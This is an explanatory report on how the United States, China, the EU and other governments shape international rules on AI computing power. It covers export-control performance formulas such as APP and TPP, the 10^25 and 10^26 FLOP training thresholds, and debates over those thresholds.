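# How States Shape International Rules on AI Computing Power

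## What rules on AI compute cover, and what it means to lead in making them

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, together with the chips and data centres that supply it. International rules on AI compute are the standards, declarations, national laws and treaties through which governments define, share, sell and limit it. The United States and China compete hardest to write these rules. The European Union, India, the Gulf states and developing countries also take part, some as buyers of chips or hosts of data centres, and nearly all as voters in United Nations bodies.

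Rules on AI compute are new and patchy. Some laws set a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a legal duty, licence requirement or ban applies. China hosts a new treaty body in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and the United States leads Pax Silica, a supply-chain coalition with a non-binding founding declaration. An article in a Chinese university journal, *全球算力治理范式重构* ("Paradigm Reconstruction of Global Computing Power Governance"), ranks missing rules first among the field's structural problems, ahead of split technical ecosystems and uneven development.

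### Chips, data centres, training and use

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. To train a model, computers run huge quantities of text, images or other data through it and repeatedly adjust the weights. Engineers measure this work by counting the individual arithmetic steps, called FLOP.

The arithmetic runs on specialised chips. Researchers began training neural networks on graphics processors around 2010 to 2012 (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), and chips designed for AI followed. One such chip now costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to the *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Demand still outstrips supply. A large training run needs thousands of chips working together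 in a data centre.

Training takes more compute than any other step in developing a model. However, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, notes in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that running finished models takes most of the compute overall, because users send millions of requests a day. A limit on chip sales therefore affects everyday users such as hospitals and banks as well as frontier laboratories, whereas a limit on training runs affects a small number of very large projects.

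Sastry and colleagues favour compute over data, algorithms or skilled people as a target for government control because it has four properties. It is detectable, since thousands of chips in one place draw a lot of power. It is excludable, because a government can keep a physical chip from a buyer, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm can pass it on. It is quantifiable, because operators can measure and report it. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a few firms dominating chip design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments can use these properties to see who is building advanced AI, steer chips towards some users and away from others, and enforce prohibitions.

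Compute looks most excludable when compared with know-how. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 a little over four months after OpenAI released o1, with roughly the same performance. American export controls could slow the supply of chips far more than the spread of methods.

Chips are harder to count than the list of properties suggests, because a foreign government has to infer how many an operator has. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates, puts the chips smuggled into China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. (One H100-equivalent is the performance of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.) Compute may be easy to count when its owner cooperates, but a rule that rivals need because they distrust each other would have to work without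 much cooperation.

One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But the supply chain also includes materials, packaging, networking hardware and services. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) divides it into 14 layers and 137 elements, and separates where firms have their headquarters from where production happens. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the chain, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four, including the assembly and testing of chips. The distinction matters because a government can put pressure on a firm based in its country or inspect a plant on its territory, though neither connection amounts to control by itself, according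 to Liu and Turobov.

Compute rules also become less effective over time. According to Egan, better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability about every eight months. At that rate, training a model of the same ability would take an eighth of the original compute after two years. Sastry and colleagues concede this, and also that small specialised models can be dangerous with little compute. Their argument is therefore best read as a case for governing the largest systems for a while after each new level of ability appears.

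### Who has the compute

The newest estimates come from Epoch AI's tracking of chip imports, published on 27 October 2026. They show that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries, including Germany and the Gulf states, share the remaining 18% or so. The method relies on customs records and on the fact that firms package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The same report puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%.

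Recent purchases make up a large share of the world's AI computing capacity because that capacity is growing so fast. It has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that pace, the stock of two years ago equals about an eleventh of today's, and a country that buys little this year quickly falls behind, however much it owned before.

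China's share depends heavily on what is counted. It has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, 何 reports, but many are weaker models, so its share of performance is nearer 10%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's median estimate puts at roughly a third of all the compute in China. An older Epoch AI estimate, for May 2025, gave China 15% and the United States about three-quarters. It used a list of known computing clusters that covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world total, so the drop from 15% to 10% may reflect the different method as much as a real change.

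The location of AI compute and its ownership matter separately for rule-making. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. The US government can therefore reach most of the world's supply by regulating five firms, including their operations abroad. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, counts more than 60 giant AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026. Only three of the 60 largest are Chinese.

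The United States has 200 times as many secure internet servers per person as a typical middle-income country and 20,000 times as many as low-income countries, according to the World Bank's *Compute*. Internet servers are only a rough stand-in for AI chips, and the gap in chips could well be wider. This inequality explains why many governments ask for access to compute at international meetings, while the United States and China argue about limits on it.

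### Rules by legal force

A technical standard is a published specification, usually voluntary, of how to define, measure or build something. Engineers from companies and governments draft it in committees. It can become binding when a law refers to it or a buyer writes it into a contract. World Trade Organization rules also require members, with some exceptions, to base their product regulations on relevant international standards. A specification for linking data centres could therefore be applied by customs officers or included in a government tender in a country that had nobody on the committee.

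A declaration is a text that governments sign or endorse without binding themselves in law. In February 2023, more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, signed a statement at The Hague on responsible military use of AI. *International Rules of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2023), a study from the government-affiliated Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, mentions the statement as a sign that the major powers can still find common ground. The study also describes international AI rules at the time as mainly "soft law", meaning non-binding texts such as declarations. Signatories that ignore a declaration lose little more than some reputation.

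National law can bind people far outside the nation. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which capped exports of compute to most countries in the world. Although no foreign parliament voted on the cap, a data centre company in Asia or Latin America would have had to plan around it because the chips it wanted fell under American jurisdiction. A weakness of this method is that the government can also drop such a rule on its own, as Washington has since done with the framework.

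A treaty binds only the states that join it. Treaties take the longest to negotiate, and one that limits compute would need verification, meaning a way for each party to check that the others are complying. A rule's legal force is only loosely related to its practical effect. For example, one country's export licence rule may affect a foreign buyer more than a declaration signed by the buyer's own president.

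### Holding the pen, voting, blocking and selling

Agenda-setting power is the ability to decide which questions a forum takes up and whose draft it works from. It differs from voting power, which is the weight of a member's vote, and from veto power, which is the ability to block a decision alone. It also differs from market power, which here means the ability to change what others do by granting or refusing something they need, such as chips or access to customers.

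A political science model that Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published in 1978 to explain votes on local budgets shows how much a government can gain by writing the draft. For example, compute rules might be scored for strictness from 0 to 100, with the present rules at 10 and the member whose vote decides the outcome preferring 40. If everyone can propose amendments, the text ends up at 40. But if one government writes the draft and the others can only accept or reject it, the deciding member will accept anything up to 70, which is as far from 40 as the present 10 is. A drafter who wants 80 therefore proposes 70 and gets it. In general, if the present rules are at *q* and the deciding member prefers *m*, the drafter can go as far as 2*m* − *q*. The drafter gains more when the present rules are further from what the deciding member wants, so drafters should gain a lot in a field with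 few rules.

The other kinds of power fit on the same scale. If a forum decides by consensus, a government content with 10 can keep everyone at 10, no matter who wrote the draft. A chip supplier can act outside the forum by attaching conditions to its sales, or it can threaten to withhold chips unless a text passes. The threat makes staying at 10 worse for the deciding member, who will then accept a wider range of texts.

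Real forums nearly always allow amendments, so the 70 overstates the drafter's advantage. The drafter still has a smaller advantage, because it writes the definitions and chooses the list of topics, and others must argue for each change. This can matter a good deal when the text is technical and few delegations have the staff to read it closely.

Commentators sometimes mix these categories. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute warned that the American diffusion framework would give Washington "a veto" over where advanced AI is built. The framework would have had that effect, but through market power backed by national law, so other countries could not have used a seat in any international body to outvote the United States.

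### Theories of who wins

The model implies fairly directly that the first mover wins, because whoever proposes a text first sets the terms and the rest must react. Lu and colleagues take this view when they urge China to become a "first mover" in international AI rulemaking and to turn its domestic experience into international rules. The theory does little to explain why others should adopt an early draft. Several governments can also propose different drafts early, in different forums.

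Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli gave a more institutional answer in *The New Global Rulers* (2011). They studied the two large international bodies for product standards, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, in which each country has a single national member. Countries with a coordinated, hierarchical domestic standards system, as in much of Europe, learn of proposals early and present a single position. The American system has many competing private standards bodies and fits the international structure badly, so American firms tend to learn of proposals late and lack a common position, even where their technology leads. Büthe and Mattli attribute the advantage to the fit between domestic and international institutions, which they call institutional complementarity.

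That explanation should favour China, whose state closely coordinates its standards work. The Tsinghua University researcher 孙 (2025) applies the same idea in *中国参与国际标准的全球治理*, a study of China's part in governing international standards. China first reformed its own institutions to match the international ones, then tried to make the international ones suit its own, and most recently has widened the channels between the two. 孙 concludes that Chinese influence in the standards institutions has grown as a result. However, influence in a standards institution is not the same as influence over what companies build, and the gap could be large for compute, where a few American firms own most of the hardware.

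Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) argues that a jurisdiction with a large consumer market, the capacity to regulate and a preference for strict rules can set global practice without negotiating, provided that its consumers cannot move away and that companies find it cheaper to make one product for everyone than separate versions. The European Union is Bradford's main case. Its reach over compute is less certain because the last two conditions are doubtful. A company can put a training run in another country, and chipmakers do sell weaker models to some markets than to others. The theory works better for finished AI services, whose European users stay where they are. Bradford's argument does not really cover American power over compute, which comes from being a seller.

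Another school, which includes Daniel Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007), studies how states choose a forum. It holds that powerful states take a question to the body where they expect to do well, and if they lose there, they may move it or start a new body. Both sides of the present contest roughly fit this theory. Lu and colleagues want the United Nations, where developing countries are numerous, to be the "main stage", and want China to coordinate those countries' positions. They complain that the United States seeks approval for its values from "small circles" of partners, through mechanisms such as the Summit for Democracy. Egan recommends that the United States form tailored partnerships with selected countries and use multilateral and standards bodies largely as a source of legitimacy.

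These theories predict different leaders. Close domestic coordination would favour China or Europe, market size would favour Europe, and forum choice would favour whichever power can persuade others to join the forum it prefers. None of the theories was developed for a good that is scarce, physical and mostly controlled by one country's firms, and it seems unlikely that any one of them will hold across standards committees, summits and export licences.

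### "Governance initiative" and its American counterpart

The phrase "governance initiative" comes from Chinese policy language. On 25 April 2025 Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the top leadership of the Chinese Communist Party, that China must "firmly grasp the initiative in AI development and governance" (牢牢掌握人工智能发展和治理主动权). The Chinese wording is from the state news agency Xinhua's report, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*, and the English is from the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Here "initiative" (主动权) means the position of the one who acts while others respond. "Governance initiative" (治理主动权) shortens Xi's phrase, which also covers development.

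The context is more domestic than the shortened phrase suggests. Xi's sentence is about Chinese innovation, industry and supervision of AI, and in the Chinese text it follows an admission of weak points in basic theory and core technologies. Xi turns to the world only at the end of the remarks, where he offers help to developing countries and calls on all parties to form global governance frameworks, standards and norms "at an early date". The published account describes compute as infrastructure for China to build and includes no proposal for an international rule on it.

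Specialists have read the phrase in different ways. Kevin Neville, a contributor to the DigiChina collection, thinks it reflects pressure on China, above all from American-led controls on semiconductors. Helen Toner of the Georgetown centre was struck by how much space the account gives to international engagement, and expected the theme to continue as the United States withdrew from international leadership. The two readings are compatible, since a government short of chips has good reason to want a say in the rules on them. The idea predates the speech. In 2023 Lu and colleagues urged China to strive "to gain the initiative in international rulemaking" and lamented that developing countries often have to passively accept standards set by others.

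American strategists tie leadership in rule-making to the supply of hardware. Egan, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the nation leading in the worldwide deployment of compute will "wield critical leverage over the rules and norms governing its use". In this view, the supplier attaches conditions to the equipment, such as security requirements for the data centre, limits on who may use it and a ban on resale. Egan's main example is the agreement that the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced in May 2025, which includes a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and the import of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) make the related claim that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead.

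A supplier plausibly has leverage over its customers, but it is less clear whether that leverage extends to general rules. A buyer can accept American terms for one data centre and still vote with China at the United Nations. Leverage also weakens with use, as Egan acknowledges. Export restrictions have made even close allies wary, and some now call for compute that does not come from the United States. The Chinese formula has the opposite problem, because a government can take the initiative in drafting rules that the owners of the chips then ignore.

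### Telling influence from activity

Governments announce far more initiatives than they carry through. The following chapters therefore use three questions to test claims of leadership: who proposed the rule's wording, whether a forum or legislature adopted it, and whether anyone's conduct changed.

Authorship is the easiest to get wrong, because similar language in two documents may come from a third. Xi's description of AI as an "international public good", for instance, may not have originated in China. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, also writing for DigiChina, traces it to statements such as one that an international dialogue on AI safety issued in Venice in 2024. That link is uncertain too, because "public good" is a stock phrase. Dated drafts with named sponsors are much better evidence of authorship than similar wording.

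Adoption usually leaves a record, such as a vote, a signature, a ratification or a publication date, but it can still mean little. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, and a text that every government can accept may well contain nothing that any of them would refuse to do.

The evidence on conduct comes from chip shipments, licence decisions, the design and location of data centres, and the specifications in buyers' tenders. It is hard to know what would have happened without the rule. For example, 何 attributes China's low share of world compute to weaker chips and export controls, and the controls surely account for some of it. But American companies have also spent so heavily on data centres that most countries would have fallen behind under any rules, and the share alone doesn't show how much of the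 gap the controls caused.

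## How computing power is measured, and who sets the thresholds

Governments regulate computing power using two measures. Export controls, the national laws that require a licence to send listed goods abroad, mostly use speed, the number of operations a chip or computer can perform each second. Laws on AI models mostly use the total number of operations performed in training the model. Engineers write the total as FLOP and the speed as FLOPS, which causes much confusion. Neither measure can substitute for the other, because a slow cluster of chips can complete a large training run given enough time.

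Every unit of computing power also counts some kinds of arithmetic and leaves out others, so whoever writes the formula settles much of what a rule will cover before anyone argues about the threshold. The best evidence comes from export controls, where officials replaced one formula in 2006 and added another in the 2020s.

### Composite theoretical performance and adjusted peak performance

For more than a decade before 2006, exporters scored computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that licenses such exports, printed the formula for the last time in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). Exporters first calculated the rate *R* of each arithmetic unit, then multiplied it by 1/3 + *W*/96, where *W* is the length in bits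 of the numbers the unit handled. A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. Finally, exporters added up the units' scores, discounting each one after the first. Four units that shared a memory and scored 100 each came to 100 + 3 × 75 = 325. Units joined only by data channels got steeper discounts as their number grew, and those beyond the 256th counted for at most 30%.

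By 2004 American officials no longer trusted the scores. Cheap microprocessors had gained fast multimedia instructions that worked on short numbers, so the scores overstated their scientific ability by as much as a factor of two. The existing formula arguably also understated the ability of vector supercomputers, special-order machines that apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once. The Departments of Defense and Energy considered these computers the most important for national security, and helped choose a new formula that would distinguish them from other machines.

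The result was adjusted peak performance (APP), a weighted sum over a computer's processors:

APP = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + … + *W*ₙ*R*ₙ

Here *R* is a processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, counting only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long. The weight *W* is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The formula came with a limit of 0.75, so a vector machine needed a licence above 0.83 trillion operations per second and a cluster of ordinary processors needed one above 2.5 trillion. Benchmark tests gave some support for the weights, but officials also wanted to stop controlling commodity clusters, partly because Chinese builders had already put such clusters on the list of the world's fastest computers.

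The American assessment produced the figure of 0.75. The proposal went in April 2005 to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (40 at the time) that coordinates export controls on arms and on goods with both civil and military uses. The members agreed to it that December. Judging by the Bureau of Industry and Security's account, this is a fairly clear case of one government turning its own draft, based on American studies, into an international rule.

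APP is a poor measure of computing power for AI because it leaves out operations on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which most AI training uses. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2020, can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but APP counts only its 64-bit operations, at most 19.5 trillion per second according to its data sheet. As a non-vector processor, the A100 would score 5.85. A standard server with eight A100s would score about 47, well below the limit for computers, which had risen to 70 by October 2023.

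### Total processing performance and the 4,800 line

The United States wrote the next formula without waiting for Wassenaar. Its October 2022 controls on AI chips combined a limit on processing performance with a limit on the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which matched the A100's processing performance but had slower links. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test for links and simplified the measure of processing performance into a single score, total processing performance (TPP). Foreign governments had no vote on the new limits. The bureau worked on them with its technical advisory committees, through which companies advise it, and received 43 public comments on the earlier rule.

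The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps (D = A × B + C) the chip can perform each second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. A data sheet's figure in teraFLOPS, or trillions of operations per second, normally includes this doubling already, so one can multiply it directly by the bit length.

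- A100: 312 × 16 = 4,992
- H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824

The A100 exceeds the main limit of 4,800 by 4%, and the H100 scores more than three times the limit. The rule's own example confirms the method, since 300 teraFLOPS at 16 bits and 600 trillion integer operations per second at 8 bits both give exactly 4,800. Multiplying speed by bit length keeps a chip's score about the same when halving the bit length doubles its speed. If the scores at different bit lengths differ, the exporter must use the highest. The exporter must also use the rate for dense calculations. Chipmakers often advertise a sparse rate, for which the chip skips zeros. Using that rate would wrongly double the H100's score to nearly 32,000.

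Buyers can get around a per-chip limit by ordering more, smaller chips. To prevent this, the Bureau of Industry and Security added performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies, counting only dies made with modern non-planar transistors. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the bureau's limits as of February 2025. The stricter category includes chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A milder category covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt.

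The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and therefore a density of about 6.04. It is just above both strict limits, which suggests that officials set them to cover it. Officials had based limits on known products before. For several of the 2006 limits, they took a chip at the old limit, scored it with the new formula and rounded the result up.

Chip designers can do the same calculations. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for Chinese customers after the 2023 rule, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 2,368, just under 2,400, and its density is about 2.9, just under 3.2. This is unusually direct evidence that a unit of measurement changed a company's behavior, though not in the way regulators hoped. The H20 also had faster memory than the H100, which TPP does not take into account. When a finished model answers users, the chip often waits for the memory to deliver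 the model's weights, so the H20 was much better at running models than its TPP suggested.

A limit on memory followed in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of refusal, for chips going from the United States to China or Macau if they have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bureau named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. AMD's data sheet lists the MI325X at about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a TPP of roughly 20,900. Here too, officials seem to have set the TPP limit to fit products they had already chosen.

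The newest limit applies to data centres rather than chips. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a total of more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H100s. The rule counts networked data centres that share work together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between buildings.

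### Estimating the compute in a training run

A common estimate for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, mainly its weights, and tokens are the pieces of words in its training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. The computer then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter, bringing the total to about six.

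Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so its estimated training compute is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (10²⁵ is a one followed by 25 zeros). That is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but well under the 10²⁶ that American laws use.

A second method multiplies chip time by chip speed. Meta reported 30.84 million hours of H100 time for this model. At roughly 400 trillion operations per second per chip, that comes to about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two methods' results differ by about a sixth, which would matter only for a model close to a threshold. The second method can also be used to compare the export limits with the training thresholds. Running at 40% of peak speed, a plausible rate for a large run, a data centre at the new limit of 758 H100s would take a little over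 a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

The parameter formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token, which can be far fewer than its total. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold. Counting all 671 billion by mistake would give 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold.

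Lawmakers also have to define which work counts as training. A recital of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, includes the compute used for pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Act counts floating-point operations, whereas American texts count "integer or floating-point operations". Neither adjusts for bit length as TPP does, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can finish sooner on the same chips, but each operation still counts the same.

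### How the European Union came to 10²⁵ and the United States to 10²⁶

The American threshold came first. In July 2023 *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at AI companies, gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a possible threshold. President Biden adopted that figure in Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Developers planning to train a model with more computing power than that had to report their plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP, a thousand times lower.

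The order also covered computing clusters with fast networking that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that rate takes about 101,000 H100 chips running 16-bit operations, and at full speed they could perform 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. The order did not specify a bit length, so an operator that counted 8-bit operations would reach the threshold with half as many chips.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the order at least showed that such reporting was administratively workable. The evidence for this is thin, because the order lasted less than fifteen months and the Commerce Department never finished the regulation that would have put the reports on a regular schedule.

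The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated uses of AI and had no compute threshold. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for the makers of general models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models, partly to protect young European developers. A threshold made a compromise possible because it could reserve the heavier duties for the largest models. The Parliament, the Council of member governments and the Commission settled on 10²⁵ in closed talks in December 2023, so it is hard to credit the number to a single author.

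The Commission later explained that the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold covered the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU threshold was therefore just below the leading American models, much as the export limit was just below the A100. The US order's threshold was above every model then in use, so it applied only to the next generation.

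In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross this threshold. The provider must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure, and evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach are comparable.

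In July 2025 the Commission added two smaller thresholds through guidelines, which needed no vote in Parliament. It will generally treat a model as general-purpose, and so subject to the Act's basic duties, if the model was trained with at least 10²³ FLOP and can generate text, or images or video from text. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

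### Which number spread

Later laws and drafts mostly used the American figure.

| Instrument | Training-compute threshold | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10²⁶ | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (agreed December 2023) | 10²⁵ | In force |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶, and a training cost above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| US AI diffusion framework, control on model weights (January 2025) | 10²⁶ | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 |
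| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | 10²⁶, with heavier duties for companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | 10²⁶ | Due to take effect January 2027 |
| Decree under South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶, together with other criteria | In effect since January 2026 |

The Californian and New York bills repeat the executive order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations", which is not in the EU Act. This wording is better evidence of copying than a shared round number, which is weak evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that advised the state's governor, also used 10²⁶ as its example when defining a threshold, three months before SB 53 became law. South Korea's case is less certain because its law uses the American compute figure but ranks AI uses by their impact,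 as the EU Act roughly does.

The revoked order has therefore had more influence on other legislators than the binding European law. By September 2024 Belfield was already describing 10²⁶ as the emerging standard. One likely reason is that a higher threshold burdens fewer companies and so is easier to pass. A government with few large developers of its own may be able to adopt it without burdening any local company.

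China has taken up the method but neither number. Belfield lists a draft Chinese AI law among the texts that tie scrutiny to compute. The AI safety framework that a national standards committee issued in September 2024 recommends registering systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning ability, but gives no figure. Thresholds vary far more in draft treaties than in laws. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) records outright bans that start anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

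This record gives little support to the claim that EU rules spread abroad, if spreading means that other legislatures copy the text. In Anu Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect, the rules can also spread through companies. A company cannot avoid the AI Act by training its model outside Europe, because the duties apply to anyone who offers the model on the EU market. California's threshold is higher than the EU's, so a company that sells in both places has to meet the EU's duties for more of its models than it does California's.

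Companies' behavior gives this route some support. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 as a way to meet the duties, although Meta refused. But several signatories had already published their own safety policies, so it is difficult to tell how much the code has changed what they do. The European threshold probably affects more of the large developers' models than any other threshold now in force, though other governments have not adopted it.

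### The case against thresholds, and the replies

Training compute is an indirect measure of danger. Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support rules based on compute thresholds. For example, DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, but DeepSeek built it on V3, whose training took a third of the compute that the EU treats as a sign of systemic risk.

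Belfield replies that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, and by then someone may have stolen it. Compute can serve as a proxy before training starts. A compute threshold also spares smaller developers, since only a few companies can afford frontier runs, which they do once or twice a year. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler more modestly recommend compute as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. The EU's presumption works roughly like this, because the Commission can add models and providers can contest the label. This seems the most defensible use of a threshold, but it leaves the regulator with the harder job of finding the dangerous models below it.

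Compute used after training is a harder problem. A developer can improve a model's answers by letting it generate many intermediate steps or several attempts for each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the EU Act with the revoked US order and finds that neither imposes any duty based on this compute. Pistillo and Villalobos identify four ways around a threshold: using a lot of compute to answer questions, fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of existing models, and expanding an already trained model.

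Broad definitions of training can close some of these gaps. The EU counts fine-tuning towards the total, and California's SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning and other material changes after the first run. Nobody has a comparable solution for the compute used to run models. *Beyond Training* says that even the most detailed technical defence of the EU threshold leaves this problem open. Hardware limits handle it better, because a chip has the same TPP whether it trains or runs a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the agency's new data centre control by the need to restrict both training and use.

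Regulators also depend on what developers tell them. Ansari notes that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check a reported training compute figure or find an unreported training run. The estimates above offer a partial check when a company publishes its parameter and token counts, but many leading developers no longer do.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date quickly. If the compute needed for a given ability halves about every eight months, as Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), then what took 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ three years later, so models of that ability can now fall far below the threshold. The compute used in the largest training runs has also doubled about every six months, on the trend that Ansari cites. At that rate, the largest runs would grow from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to more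 than 10²⁷ in three years. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above 10²⁵, whereas the negotiators had one or two in mind.

The usual reply is that governments can change the thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites the AI Act, which lets the Commission change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the Parliament or the member governments object. South Korea's government can amend its decree. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

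Export officials have changed their thresholds quite often. The American limit for computers rose from 260 to 2,000 million theoretical operations per second in 1998, and the APP limit rose from 0.75 to 70 between 2006 and 2023. One American rule includes scheduled increases. A chip fabricator may not know how fast a customer's finished chip will be, so the Bureau of Industry and Security lets it estimate the number of transistors from the die's area and the manufacturing process. The fabricator can clear a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors if it packages the chip itself outside China and other listed countries. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule has since narrowed such options for some designers.

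The AI Act has no such schedule, and as of September 2026 the Commission had left the 10²⁵ threshold unchanged. Erben and colleagues, whose proposal Ansari describes, want it raised to 10²⁶ and reviewed periodically. That would bring the number of covered models back to a level a regulator can examine closely. It would also give the European Union the same threshold as California, New York and South Korea, which a US order introduced three years earlier.

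## Technical standards bodies and China's standards for computing power networks

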